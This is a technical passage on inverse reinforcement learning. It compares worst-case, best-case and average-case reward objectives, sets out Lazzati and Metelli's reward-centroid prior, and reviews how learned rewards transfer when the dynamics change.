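### When a constraint removes the expert's choice

With an optimal expert, the objectives can part even if the dynamics stay the same. Suppose a restaurant offers four dishes, a, b, c and d, and a regular customer always orders d. One evening d has sold out, and the waiter has to choose for her. In the notation for constraints, dish d has cost 1 and the budget is 0. There is only one decision, so the return is simply the reward of the dish. The waiter treats the customer as an optimal expert and believes that one of two rewards is hers. Listing the dishes in order, they are

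r_a = (1, 0, 0.6, 1) and r_b = (0, 1, 0.6, 1).

Dish d is a best choice under both r_a and r_b, so we can't tell the two apart from her past orders, however many we have. Under r_a, she would like dish a as much as d, and b would be worthless. Under r_b, she would like b as much as d, and a would be worthless. Dish c is decent under both.

The example and its calculations are original to this reference. The table gives the recommendations for these two rewards and for two variations. The average weights r_a by 0.7 and r_b by 0.3, except in the last row, where it weights all the rewards equally.

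| Rewards that fit | Best case | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_a and r_b | a or b (regret 0 or 1) | c (regret 0.4) | a (mean regret 0.3) |
| r_a and 10 × r_b | a or b (regret 0, or up to 10 for a and 1 for b) | b with probability 0.78, otherwise c (largest regret 0.87) | b (mean regret 0.7) |
| Every reward from 0 to 1 that makes d best | a, b, c or any mix (regret up to 1) | a, b and c equally often (largest regret 0.67) | no preference (mean regret 0.2) |

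A best-case waiter plans for one of the two rewards and serves a or b. The dish is ideal if he picked the right reward and has a regret of 1 otherwise. If he knows of a bad choice, the rule from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* can break the tie between the rewards. Suppose he knows that b is much worse than d for this customer. The gap between d and b is 1 under r_a and 0 under r_b, so he plans for r_a and serves a. If he uses c as the bad choice instead, the gap is 0.4 under both rewards and the tie remains.

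A worst-case waiter serves c, which has a regret of 0.4 under either reward. No mixture of dishes has a lower worst-case regret. With equal weight on the two rewards, c has a mean regret of 0.4, while a and b have 0.5 each. Every mixture therefore has a mean regret of at least 0.4, and its largest regret cannot be below its mean. In Lazzati and Metelli's terms, the customer's past orders have an uninformativeness of 0.4 for this decision, up from zero when d was on the menu.

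Under the average-case objective, the mean rewards of a, b and c are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6, so the waiter serves a and accepts a 30% chance of a regret of 1. If the weight on r_a is between 0.4 and 0.6, he serves c, as the worst-case waiter does. If it is below 0.4, he serves b.

If the set of rewards is closed and bounded, the minimax theorem guarantees that the worst-case policy also has the smallest average regret under some weighting of the rewards. Statisticians call this weighting the least favourable prior. Someone who recommends the worst-case policy is therefore acting as if they held that prior, even if they would not defend it.

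Serving c instead of a raises the mean regret by 0.1 and lowers the largest regret from 1 to 0.4. Under the blend of mean loss and tail loss that Brown and colleagues proposed, the better choice depends on κ, the weight on the mean. If the tail covers the worst 30% of cases or less, the waiter should serve a when κ is above 6/7 and c when it is below.

With weights of 0.55 on r_a and 0.45 on r_b, dish a is best under the most probable reward, r_a, but dish c has the highest mean reward. Dish c is not the best under either r_a or r_b alone, so a waiter who plans for only one of them will never serve it.

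The average-case policy is one of the policies that the best-case objective allows, because an average of feasible rewards is itself feasible. This holds for all three models of the expert, if the noise level is known. For example, any weighted average of r_a and r_b also makes d a best choice, so it is a feasible reward too. A best-case waiter who considered the even average, (0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 1), would serve c. The average-case objective adds a reason to choose the average over the other feasible rewards.

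We can also use average regret to choose the most useful next demonstration. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds the smallest average regret that any policy can achieve in each environment under current beliefs, then asks the expert to act in the environment where this value is largest. If that largest value is zero, planning with the posterior mean is optimal in every available environment. The same idea applies to menus. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the smallest average regret is 0 on the full menu, 0.3 if only d is missing and 0.12 if both a and d are missing. The waiter should therefore watch what the customer orders when only d is missing. She would take a under r_a and b under r_b, so her order would reveal which reward is hers.

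### Changing the scale of one reward

Multiplying r_b by 10 gives (0, 10, 6, 10). This doesn't change the customer's preferences under r_b, and d is still a best choice, so her past orders fit the new reward as well as the old one. A best-case waiter who has already settled on r_a or r_b serves the same dish as before, but the scaling may change which reward he selects in the first place. With c as the baseline, the gap is now 0.4 under r_a and 4 under the enlarged r_b, so the gap rule selects r_b.

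The average-case choice changes from a to b. The mean rewards of dishes a, b and c are now 0.7, 3 and 2.22. Multiplying a reward by 10 has the same effect on the average-case choice as multiplying its weight by 10, so the waiter acts as if he thought r_b had a probability of 3/3.7, or 81%, on the original scale. Much smaller factors also change the choice. Dish c overtakes a at a factor of about 1.56, and b overtakes c at 3.5.

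The worst-case waiter also moves towards b. Under the enlarged r_b, dish a has a regret of 10 and c has a regret of 4. If he serves b with probability q and c otherwise, the regrets are

0.4 + 0.6q under r_a, and 4(1 − q) under 10 × r_b.

They are equal at q = 3.6/4.6, or about 0.78, where both are about 0.87. Mixing a and b instead gives 0.91 at best.

*Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023), which studies decisions from unrepresentative data, notes that minimax-regret policies often randomise when the learner can. A waiter who must choose one dish would serve b, with a largest regret of 1.

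The change of units that enlarged r_b moves the policy that minimises the largest regret towards b, but moves the policy that maximises the lowest return towards a. Dishes b and c earn high rewards under the enlarged r_b, so the low returns now come mainly from r_a. A waiter who maximises the lowest return therefore serves a with probability 0.84 and c otherwise, which guarantees an expected return of 0.94.

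None of these changes reflects anything the customer did, because an optimal expert's behaviour does not determine the scale of her reward. Requiring the best and worst dishes to differ by exactly 1 under every reward would fix the scale and return r_b to its original form, but her orders do not support that requirement either.

### Allowing every reward between 0 and 1

Assuming that only two rewards were possible was already a strong assumption. Dish c looked safe only because both rewards gave it 0.6, and the customer's orders do not support that figure. Suppose the waiter adds a third reward, (1, 1, 0, 1), under which c is worthless. The worst-case policy then serves c with probability 5/11 and a and b with probability 3/11 each, and the largest regret rises from 0.4 to 0.45. The average-case objective hardly changes if the new reward has a small weight, so with a weight of 1%, taken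 evenly from the other two, the waiter still serves a.

At the other extreme, he could allow every reward from 0 to 1 that makes d a best choice. Dishes a, b and c can then have any rewards in that range. The most damaging reward gives 1 to whichever of the three the waiter serves least often and 0 to the other two. If he serves that dish with probability m, the regret is 1 − m. The largest possible m is 1/3, so the worst-case policy serves all three equally often, and its largest regret is 2/3.

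If every reward in this set has the same weight, all policies score the same on average. The reward of d is distributed like the largest of four uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, so its mean is 0.8. Each of the three remaining dishes is equally likely to have any reward between 0 and the reward of d, so its mean is 0.4. Every policy for choosing among these three therefore has the same mean return. The best of the three has a mean reward of 0.6, so every such policy also has a mean regret of 0.2.

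In such a tie, comparing worst cases can help without increasing mean regret. Always serving a has the same mean regret as serving the three dishes equally often, but its largest regret is 1, compared with 2/3 for the equal mix, so the equal mix seems the better choice. The lowest return is 0 for every policy, because all three dishes may be worth 0, so it cannot separate these two. This fits the observation in *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* that people regard minimax regret as less pessimistic than maximising the lowest outcome.

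However, a prior that gives c even a slightly higher mean than a and b would break the tie, and the average-case waiter would then serve c every time. The worst-case policy would stay the same as long as the set did.

If the customer had chosen by softmax and sometimes ordered the other dishes, the waiter would not have had this problem. Her orders would have shown how she ranks a, b and c, just as the commuter's detours show how the commuter ranks the side roads.

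## How the set of rewards is bounded and weighted

Worst-case methods need a limit on the rewards they guard against, and average-case methods need both a limit and a weight for each reward. Demonstrations supply neither, so the user must choose them. A common default restricts every reward value to between −1 and 1 and weights all such rewards equally. Lazzati and Metelli, in their paper on reward centroids, argue that this default is less neutral than it looks. Their replacement leads to very simple formulas, but it also depends on choices.

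### Why the set needs a bound

Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three actions in which every policy has an infinite worst-case regret. The expert always takes the first action at the start. In her environment, each action leads to a different state, where she then stays. In the target environment, the first action keeps the learner at the start, while the other two work as before. Take any large number K and consider two rewards:

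- The first reward gives 0 for every action at the start and K for every action elsewhere. In the expert's environment all three actions are then equally good, so this reward fits her behaviour. In the target environment, a learner who always takes the first action earns nothing, while one who leaves earns K at every later step.
- The second reward gives K for the first action at the start and for every action in the state it used to lead to, and 0 for everything else. The first action is the expert's best choice, so this reward fits too. In the target environment, a learner loses part of a steady income of K by ever taking another action.

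With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the first action has a regret of 9K under the first reward, and always taking the second action has a regret of 10K under the second. Randomising doesn't help, because any policy that sometimes takes an action other than the first has regret proportional to K under the second reward. K has no upper limit, so every policy has infinite worst-case regret and the objective cannot rank them.

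The average fails for a different reason, which is that an unbounded set of rewards has no uniform prior. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes a prior as a density whose integral over a region is the probability that the true reward lies there. Its integral over all rewards must therefore be 1. A positive constant has an infinite integral over an unbounded set, and rescaling the constant can't make that integral 1.

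Suppose the planner is unsure only about V(office), the commuter's value of being at the office, and spreads the weight evenly between −M and M. The probability that V(office) lies between −10 and 10 is 10/M, which shrinks to zero as M grows. In the limit, every finite range has probability zero, although the true value must lie in one of them. The mean also has no definite value, because it depends on how the range is extended. It is 0 for a range from −M to M and M/2 for a range from −M to 2M, although both ranges cover the whole line as M grows.

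Statisticians sometimes use such "improper" priors because the data can turn them into proper posteriors. But the commuter's choices can't do that, since they carry no information about V(office).

### What a uniform prior implies about behaviour

Ramachandran and Amir included the uniform prior among their options, and *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes it throughout. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recommends it for a user who knows only the range of the reward, which sounds like the right choice.

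But a prior over rewards, combined with a model of behaviour, also implies a prior over policies. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) writes the two as a single joint distribution. Lazzati and Metelli calculate what the uniform prior implies in an environment with two states and two actions in each. The states could be a study and a workshop. In the study, a woman can read or walk to the workshop. In the workshop, she can paint or try the locked door, and she stays there either way. The discount factor is close to 1, so only long-run rewards matter.

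She has four deterministic policies. Reading in the study, and painting whenever she finds herself in the workshop, is optimal when

r(read) ≥ r(paint) ≥ r(try the door).

The reward for walking through can be anything, because a single step hardly matters in the long run. The box of rewards has volume 2⁴ = 16, and the part that satisfies the condition has volume 2 × 4/3 = 8/3, or a sixth of the box. The fraction is a sixth because the other three rewards are equally likely to fall in any of six orders, and the condition allows only one.

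Under the uniform prior, the two policies of staying in the study have a probability of one sixth each, and the two policies of walking through have one third each. Walking through is more likely because it lets her choose the better of two rewards, while staying offers only one. The chance that she prefers the workshop is therefore two thirds before anyone has watched her. If the workshop offered nine activities instead of two, the chance would be 90%.

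Restricting rewards to depend only on the state, as Ramachandran and Amir did, can make the imbalance more extreme. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with two states, where one action keeps the agent in its current state and the other switches states. Always switching is optimal only if both states have exactly the same reward, so the set of rewards that make this policy optimal has zero volume.

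When the expert is noisy, her behaviour can be inconsistent with every reward in the box. For example, with one state, two actions and an entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1, her policy fixes the difference between the two rewards, so the rewards that fit lie on a line. Measured along one axis, the part of that line inside the box has length 2 if she picks both actions equally often, and 2 − log 2 ≈ 1.31 if she picks one twice as often as the other. If she picks one more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the other, no reward in the box fits.

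The commuter who makes occasional detours is such a case. She drives to the office by the motorway 16 times as often as by the coast road. With λ = 1, the rewards of the two routes must therefore differ by log 16 ≈ 2.77, but two rewards between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2. No rewards in this box fit her behaviour, so a worst-case or average-case method that used it would have none to work with.

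In the uniform prior's favour, Lazzati and Metelli prove that, for an optimal expert, it gives every deterministic policy the same weight on average over randomly drawn dynamics. For any dynamics that make one policy more likely than another, swapping the effects of the two policies' actions gives equally probable dynamics that do the reverse. The prior therefore has no built-in preference for particular action labels, but a user faces a single environment rather than the average.

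*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024), which studies rewards that depend on past events, reports replacing the uniform prior after early experiments. The new prior favours simple rewards, in which most events earn nothing and leave the reward rule unchanged. This is a sensible use of knowledge about the task, but Lazzati and Metelli want a prior for users who have no such knowledge.

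### Bounding values instead of rewards

Their replacement limits the optimal values and advantages rather than the rewards themselves. Every reward that makes a policy π optimal equals V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) plus the advantage of the action, which is 0 for π's own actions and at most 0 for the rest. Each choice of values and advantages gives one reward. The volume of the resulting set of rewards is therefore the volume of the allowed values and advantages multiplied by the factor by which this formula scales volume.

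Changing the advantage of an unused action changes one reward by the same amount, so advantages cause no stretching. The factor comes only from the equations for π's own actions, r = (I − γP_π)V, where the matrix P_π holds the transition probabilities under π. It equals

D_π = |det(I − γP_π)|,

and it differs between policies. Lazzati and Metelli cancel it by choosing the limits

|V(s)| ≤ B_V · D_π^(−1/S) and |advantage| ≤ B_A,

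where S is the number of states and B_V and B_A are positive constants. Each value can then vary over an interval of length 2B_V · D_π^(−1/S), and each of the S(A − 1) other advantages over an interval of length B_A, where A is the number of actions. The volume for π is

D_π × (2B_V · D_π^(−1/S))^S × B_A^(S(A−1)) = (2B_V)^S × B_A^(S(A−1)),

which no longer depends on π. The table shows how this works for the study and the workshop. The shares of the box are for a discount factor close to 1, and the other columns are for γ = 0.9.

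| Choice in the study | Share of the box, per policy | Factor D_π | Limit on values | New volume, per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 1/6 | 0.01 | 10 B_V | 4 B_V² B_A² |
| Walk through | 1/3 | 0.1 | 3.16 B_V | 4 B_V² B_A² |

Noisy experts don't need the correction by D_π. Changing such an expert's policy shifts the flat sheet of rewards that fit without stretching it, so equal limits on V already give equal areas. The user only has to set B_A high enough to admit the expert's rarest action. For an entropy-regularised expert this means B_A ≥ λ log(1/π_min), where π_min is the smallest probability she gives to any action. The softmax expert needs the same limit with β in place of λ. (Lazzati and Metelli state a weaker condition, β log(1/(Aπ_min)), which would be 1.90 for the commuter with β = 1. Her coast road has an advantage of −2.77.)

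The new set contains the box if the constants are large enough, but it can be much larger than the box, although Lazzati and Metelli describe the two as close in size. With γ = 0.9 and an optimal expert, the smallest value their result allows for both constants is 19. The reward for walking through to the workshop can then lie anywhere between −380 and 361.

### The average reward in closed form

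The average-case policy is found by planning with the mean reward, so a user only needs to compute the mean over the part of the new set that fits the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli call this mean the reward centroid. With most priors, finding it takes long sampling runs, but here it can be computed with a formula.

When an optimal expert visits every state, the expert's action has an advantage of 0 and every other action has an advantage spread evenly between −B_A and 0. The allowed range for each V(s) is symmetric around zero, so the values average to zero and drop out of the mean reward. The mean reward is therefore 0 for the expert's action and −B_A/2 for every other action. Adding B_A/2 to every reward and then dividing by B_A/2 gives means of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the rest, and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

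If the expert never visits some state, the demonstrations fit every possible choice of action there, and these choices all have the same volume. A given action is the optimal one in a share 1/A of that volume and has a mean advantage of −B_A/2 in the rest. Its mean reward is

−(B_A/2) × (A − 1)/A,

which the same rescaling turns into 1 − (A − 1)/A = 1/A. The full centroid for an optimal expert is therefore

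- 1 for the expert's action in a state she visits,
- 0 for any other action in a state she visits,
- 1/A for every action in a state she never visits.

For noisy experts who visit every state, the values again average to zero and only the advantage remains. After dividing by λ or β, the centroid is

log π(a|s) for the entropy-regularised expert, and log[π(a|s) / max π(a′|s)] for the softmax expert.

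The limits B_V and B_A do not appear in these formulas. This is an advantage over the worst-case objective, whose value can depend heavily on the bound. The centroid also averages only rewards that fit the expert's behaviour, so it avoids the conflict that Choi and Kim found between that behaviour and the posterior mean.

However, the centroid is, up to rescaling, one of the rewards that fit: the one with V = 0 in every state. For a noisy expert, a best-case learner that selected V = 0 would choose the same reward without averaging. When the commuter's town road loops back home, a planner using the softmax centroid chooses the motorway only because the range for V(office) is centred on zero. If the range ran from −20 to 0, its mean would be −10 and the planner would send her round the loop.

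The entropy-regularised formula also lowers the rewards at the office when the commuter has many activities there that she likes equally. If she spreads her time evenly over n activities, each has a centroid reward of −log n. In the loop example, the motorway then returns −0.22 − 9 log n and circling returns −19.0, so the planner takes the motorway with three activities but circles with nine or more. The expert's own objective would offset this with an entropy bonus of log n at each step, but the planner maximises return without the bonus. The softmax centroid avoids the problem because it gives all n activities a reward of 0.

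### Estimating the centroid

All three algorithms need only recorded states and actions, not transition probabilities. They don't solve a planning problem until the user has a target environment. For an optimal expert, the algorithm lists the states and state-action pairs in the data and fills in 1, 0 or 1/A. For noisy experts, it counts how often each action appears in each state, raises any frequency below a chosen floor to that floor, and takes logarithms. Without the floor, an action missing from the data would have a reward of minus infinity.

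One visit to a state is enough to learn what a deterministic expert does there. The only danger is that the data miss a state altogether. If each trajectory visits the rarest state with probability p or more, N trajectories miss any given state with probability at most (1 − p)^N. Adding this up over the n states that the expert visits shows that the estimated centroid is exactly right with probability 1 − δ if

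N ≥ log(n/δ) / p.

With 50 states, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.1, this gives 70 trajectories. Each must have at least as many steps as there are states, so that every state the expert can reach has some chance of appearing. The total is therefore at least 3,500 recorded steps. Longer trajectories raise p but take more steps each, so the best length depends on the environment.

A noisy expert requires much more data, because the algorithm has to estimate probabilities. For the entropy-regularised expert, Lazzati and Metelli state that every centroid reward is within ε of its true value with probability 1 − δ if

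N ≥ 16 log²(4SA/δ) / (p ε² π_min).

With the same 50 states, 5 actions, ε = 0.5 and π_min = 0.05, the bound is about 1.3 million trajectories. For the softmax expert it is about 3 million. An error of 0.5 is sizeable because it allows a probability estimate to be off by a factor of 1.65, and in the worst case it could reduce the chosen policy's return under the centroid by 10 when γ′ = 0.9.

The proof doesn't quite establish the first figure. It bounds the error in log π by the error in π divided by π_min, and the number of trajectories depends on the square of the error, so the proof gives π_min² in the denominator. This raises the figure from 1.3 million to about 25 million. The stated rate is probably still right, because estimates of small probabilities vary less than the proof assumes. The bound also looks very loose. A rough calculation that treats the frequencies as normally distributed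 suggests that 10,000 to 20,000 trajectories would be enough in this example.

Lazzati and Metelli did not compare their algorithms with the Bayesian samplers. They consider the comparison unfair, since a sampler would have to approximate a mean that the formula gives directly. The formulas take little computation, and each simulation took a few seconds on a laptop.

### Simulations with reversed controls

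The simulations used a 10 × 10 grid with five actions, four for moving and one for staying put. In the target environment the moves were reversed, so choosing left moved the agent right. Some versions also had a different start, a different discount factor or a block of forbidden cells. Lazzati and Metelli assumed that the learner knew the expert's exact policy in the cells the expert visited, so the simulations did not test the data bounds.

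The optimal expert moves right for a few cells and stops. The noisy expert follows a random policy that covers part of the grid. In both cases the learned policy went to cells the expert had visited and pressed the same buttons there. It behaved much like a "mimic" policy, which makes the discounted visits in the target environment as close as possible to the expert's original ones. The main difference is that the mimic gives more weight to cells the expert visited often, whereas the centroid treats all visited cells alike. When forbidden cells blocked the way and γ′ was 0.9, the mimic took the detour to the far side, but the entropy-regularised centroid policy went to visited cells nearby. With γ′ = 0.99, the centroid policy also took the detour.

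What replaying leads to can depend on the discount factor γ′. Suppose the expert starts away from the edge, walks five cells to the right and stops. With the controls reversed, the learner can reach the expert's final cell by pressing left five times, for a reward of 0 each time, and then earn 1 per step by staying there. It can also press right in the first cell for a reward of 1, which moves it left into an unvisited cell, then step back for a reward of 0.2 and repeat. With γ′ = 0.95, the first plan returns 15.5 and the second 12.2, so the learner walks to where the expert stopped. With γ′ = 0.7, the returns are 0.56 and 2.24, so the learner steps back and forth beside the start.

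Lazzati and Metelli prove that if an optimal or softmax expert visited every state and no constraint applies, the centroid reward recommends the expert's favourite actions in any environment, whatever its dynamics. This can defeat the expert's purpose. If the expert pressed right to reach a place on the right, and a new environment swaps the effects of the left and right buttons, the expert would now want to press left. The centroid policy would keep pressing right because the centroid rewards pressing that button rather than reaching the place.

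The simulations never specify the expert's true reward, so they show how the policies act but cannot measure regret or whether the expert would approve. Lazzati and Metelli also compare these policies with a "best-case" policy that planned for a randomly sampled reward and behaved little like the expert. This comparison is weaker than it seems because, according to their description, they sampled the advantages of the other actions between −0.5 and 0.5, while a reward that fits the expert's behaviour cannot give those actions positive advantages. Each cell has four other actions, so the sampled reward rates at least one of them above the expert's choice 15 times out of 16. Much of the mismatch may therefore come from rewards that never explained the expert's behaviour.

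### How neutral the new weights are

Lazzati and Metelli don't claim that experts draw their rewards from the new prior. They present it as a mathematical tool for building an objective that gives every policy equal weight. But a further result of theirs shows that this equal weight matters less than one would expect. They let the user give each policy π its own weight q(π) and recalculate the centroid for an optimal expert. In the states she visits, it is still 1 for her action and 0 for the others, whatever the weights. In an unvisited state, the reward for an action becomes the probability under q that the expert would take it there, given what she did elsewhere. (The printed formula has the probability that she would take a different action. With three actions and equal weights, that would give 2/3 instead of 1/3.)

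Equal weighting affects the centroid only in states the expert never visited. In all other states, the centroid depends on two other choices, centring values on zero and giving all unused actions the same average shortfall.

These choices can change which policy the planner picks. Suppose the woman reads in the study and paints in the workshop. Someone then unlocks the workshop door, so that trying it leads back to the study. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the mean rewards are about 0.5 for reading, 0 for painting and −0.5 for trying the door. Going back to read has a return of about 49 and painting forever has a return of 0, so the planner sends her back. That makes sense, because she could have moved to the workshop for good but chose to stay in the study. Under the centroid, reading and painting both earn 1 and trying the door earns 0, so the planner keeps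 her painting.

The two answers differ because the new set includes enormous one-off rewards. In roughly half of the set, she prefers the workshop to the study but stays away because walking through is extremely unpleasant. With γ = 0.9 and both constants at 19, the average regret over the rewards in the new set that fit her behaviour is about 255 for painting and 265 for going back. Both figures are large because, under nearly half of these rewards, the best plan is to circle between the rooms and repeatedly collect the reward for walking through. The planner's preference for painting rests on a small difference between two large expected losses. If the user believes that one unpleasant step could outweigh a lifetime in the better room, the new set is reasonable. Otherwise, the box seems to describe her preferences better, even though it gives the four policies unequal weight.

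Equal weight over policies also depends on how the user describes the actions. Listing the two lanes of the town road as separate actions on a map changes nothing about the commuter, but it raises the share of the commuter's policies that use the town road from a third to half and lowers the reward of an unvisited state from 1/3 to 1/4.

A Bayesian might object to a prior that depends on the environment. The stretch factor D_π depends on the transitions, so building a new road would change the prior over what the commuter wants. For the same reason, weights set equal in the expert's environment can be unequal in the target environment, where the learner has to act. Lazzati and Metelli prove this with an example much like the study. Both actions in the first state keep the expert there, so each is best in half of the prior's volume. In the target environment, the second action leads to another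 state. With B_V = 1 and a discount factor close to 1, moving is then best in two thirds of the volume if B_A = 2, and in almost three quarters if B_A is large, which is as big an imbalance as the one the new prior was meant to remove.

The treatment of unvisited states can matter a lot. An optimal expert's centroid gives them a reward of 1/A, compared with 0 for acting differently from her in a familiar state. Planning with the centroid therefore favors entering a new state over departing from her actions in a familiar one. For noisy experts, the formulas assume that she visits every state, and the algorithms assign any unvisited state the logarithm of the floor. The simulations used a floor of one in a million, so every step in an unvisited cell had a reward of about −14 and the policy returned quickly to familiar cells. A floor of one in a thousand would have made that reward −6.9. The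 user would have to justify the choice of floor like any other assumption about the reward.

All of these results assume a finite number of states, and in practice the number must be small because the algorithms treat each state separately. A robot that records its joint angles to several decimal places may never be in exactly the same state twice, so almost every state it reaches later would count as unvisited. Lazzati and Metelli identify this restriction as the main limitation of their approach and leave open what additional structure would let it scale.

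## How the policies fare in new environments

Researchers can check whether a policy still does well after the environment changes if the experiment has a known reward or a visible goal, which Lazzati and Metelli's grid simulations lack. Early transfer experiments suggest that single fitted rewards transfer poorly, though not always because the learner picked the wrong reward from the feasible set.

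### Three experiments where transfer failed

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, taught a robot arm to pour almonds from one cup into another. They guided the arm by hand through 25 to 30 demonstrations and used these to train a neural network to represent a cost (a negative reward). They then moved the target cup to two new positions. The robot succeeded 34% of the time when it reused the learned cost there, and 84.7% of the time when they repeated the cost learning at the new positions with the same demonstrations but fresh attempts by the robot. In an easier task, placing a plate in a dish rack, the robot succeeded every time with the reused cost.

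The robot's dynamics did not change, so potential shaping cannot explain the low success rate. Finn and colleagues think the demonstrations covered only a small part of the possible variation, so the cost function was reliable only near them. This fits the earlier observation that demonstrations barely constrain the rewards of unvisited states.

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) changed the dynamics after training. In one task, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and they moved the wall so that the open route was on the other side. With rewards that depended on both state and action, the point went back to the old, blocked route. In another task, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and then they disabled and shrank two of its front legs. A policy that GAIL had learned with the healthy body was nearly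 optimal for that body, but it did not move the damaged ant forward at all.

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner who sees only how often the expert visits each state and tries to match those visits in an environment with different dynamics. In one example, one action leads to a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other leads to a bad state that gives −1 per step. In the expert's environment, the good action leads to the bad state with probability ε. In the learner's environment, the good action always works, so the learner can match the expert's visits only by choosing the bad action with probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this reduces the learner's return by 1.8 from a maximum of 9.

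In this example, the learner's fitted reward still ranks the good state above the bad one. A planner that maximised return under that reward would always choose the good action and lose nothing. The loss comes from copying the expert's accidents, so the example is an argument against matching the expert's visits rather than against planning with a fitted reward. Of these three papers, the one by Fu and co-authors gives the clearest evidence that a reward can fit the expert's behaviour and still fail because the dynamics changed.

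### How a reward can carry the old dynamics

Like GAIL, Fu and colleagues' method trains a discriminator to tell the expert's actions from the learner's. The discriminator has a special form:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / [exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)],

where π is the learner's policy and f is the function that training adjusts. Once the learner acts exactly like the expert, an ideal discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, which means exp(f(s,a)) = π(a|s). The learned reward is therefore f = log π, the expert's advantage when λ = 1.

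The reward log π explains the expert's behaviour perfectly, but it measures each action's advantage, which combines the action's own reward with the value of the state it leads to. The expert may value these separately. If the dynamics change, the action may lead somewhere else, but log π still includes the value of the old destination.

Fu and colleagues illustrate this with three states, pictured here as a hall, a kitchen and a cellar. In the hall, button a opens the kitchen and button b opens the cellar. From either room, the only move is back to the hall. The original reward function gives 1 for leaving the kitchen, −1 for leaving the cellar and 0 for pressing a button. A second gives 1 for pressing a, −1 for pressing b and 0 for leaving either room. With no discounting, the two differ only by shaping, so pressing a is optimal under both. If an electrician swaps the wires, a opens the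 cellar and b opens the kitchen. Pressing b is then optimal under the original reward, but pressing a is still optimal under the second, so an agent that optimizes the second goes to the cellar every time.

Their remedy is to let the reward depend only on the current state. They split f into two parts,

f(s,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

and keep only g as the reward for the new environment. The function h takes up the shaping. If every action has a certain outcome and the true reward depends only on the state, training that reaches the ideal f gives the true reward as g and the optimal value function as h, each up to a constant.

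This also requires the dynamics to link all the states. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. The commuter's map fails this condition even if we treat each road as a state. Home leads to the three roads, but every road leads only to the office, so nothing links the roads to the office. We could raise the reward of all three roads and lower the office's without changing her behaviour, so we still could not tell from a state-only reward whether she likes driving or her job.

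Linking all the states is not enough when outcomes are random, although one of Fu and colleagues' theorems does not exclude that case. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to one of two rooms after every step, whatever the agent does. Each room can lead to either room, so the rooms are linked, but every state-only reward predicts the same behaviour, so the data reveal nothing about the reward. The proof assumes that all the states an action might lead to have the same shaping value, but only the average has to be the same for every action. The correct condition is that constants are the only functions of state whose expected next value never depends on the action.

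### What the state-only restriction gains and costs

In small random environments with 16 states and four actions, the state-only version of Fu and colleagues' method recovered the true reward. When the transitions changed, the policy based on that reward was optimal, while the policy based on a state-action reward did only slightly better than random. In the maze with the moved wall, only the state-only version reached the goal consistently.

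With the state-only reward, the damaged ant learned a new gait, turning to face forward and crawling on its two hind legs. Its average score over five runs was 130.3, compared with −58.8 for the copied GAIL policy. The learned reward was enough to get the ant moving, but a policy trained on the true reward scored much higher, at 315.5. An older adversarial method scored about −44 with either type of reward, but it had also learned poorly with the healthy body, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of restricting the reward to states.

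Restricting the reward to states can also hurt performance when the environment stays the same. On a simulated half-cheetah in its original environment, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the state-action version scored 1,839.8. If part of the true reward depends on the action, such as a penalty for effort, a state-only reward cannot represent it. Similarly, if the map treats roads as actions, a state-only reward cannot represent a commuter's preference for one road over another and would predict that she takes all three roads equally often.

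### The same reward as an average-case choice

Lazzati and Metelli show that, for an entropy-regularised expert who visits every state, the reward log π is the centroid under their prior. Planning with it therefore minimises average regret in any target environment, including ones like the hall with swapped wires, where Fu and colleagues show that log π can lead to the worst policy.

Both results are correct because they concern different sets of possible rewards. Suppose the expert in the hall has the room-based reward, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The kitchen's value is 2 higher than the cellar's, so she prefers a to b by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and presses a 86% of the time. An observer who sees only her choices can infer the total preference of 1.8 but not how much of it, u, comes from where the buttons lead and how much, 1.8 − u, comes from liking button a itself.

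Swapping the wires reverses the part that depends on the rooms and leaves the other part alone. Her preference for a over b becomes

(1.8 − u) − u = 1.8 − 2u.

If her reward depends only on the rooms, u is 1.8 and the new preference is −1.8, so she should press b. Lazzati and Metelli's prior centres the values of both rooms on zero, so u averages 0, the average preference stays at 1.8, and their planner keeps pressing a.

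The table shows each policy's regret after the swap for two experts who behaved identically before it. The worst-case policy limits the value of every state to between −10 and 10.

| Method | Choice after the swap | Regret if she cares only about the rooms | Regret if she cares only about the buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case, any fitted reward | a or b | 9.5 or 0 | 0 or 9.5 |
| Best case, state-only reward | b | 0 | 9.5 |
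| Average case, Lazzati and Metelli's prior | a | 9.5 | 0 |
| Worst case | a with probability 0.525 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The average-case method gives the same answer as the state-only method if the user gives it the same assumption. Suppose the user believes with probability q that only the rooms matter, and otherwise accepts Lazzati and Metelli's prior. The average of u is then 1.8q, and pressing b is better whenever q is above one half. Most people would probably put q well above one half for a robot that has to reach a place, but they might not for someone choosing between a scenic road and a fast one.

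The goals in the maze and ant tasks depend mostly on states, and the state-only method took advantage of this, so the results do not seem to be evidence against averaging. Lazzati and Metelli's centroid is meant for users who cannot assume that goals depend mostly on states, but a user who can make that assumption is better off using it.

### What experts in other environments reveal

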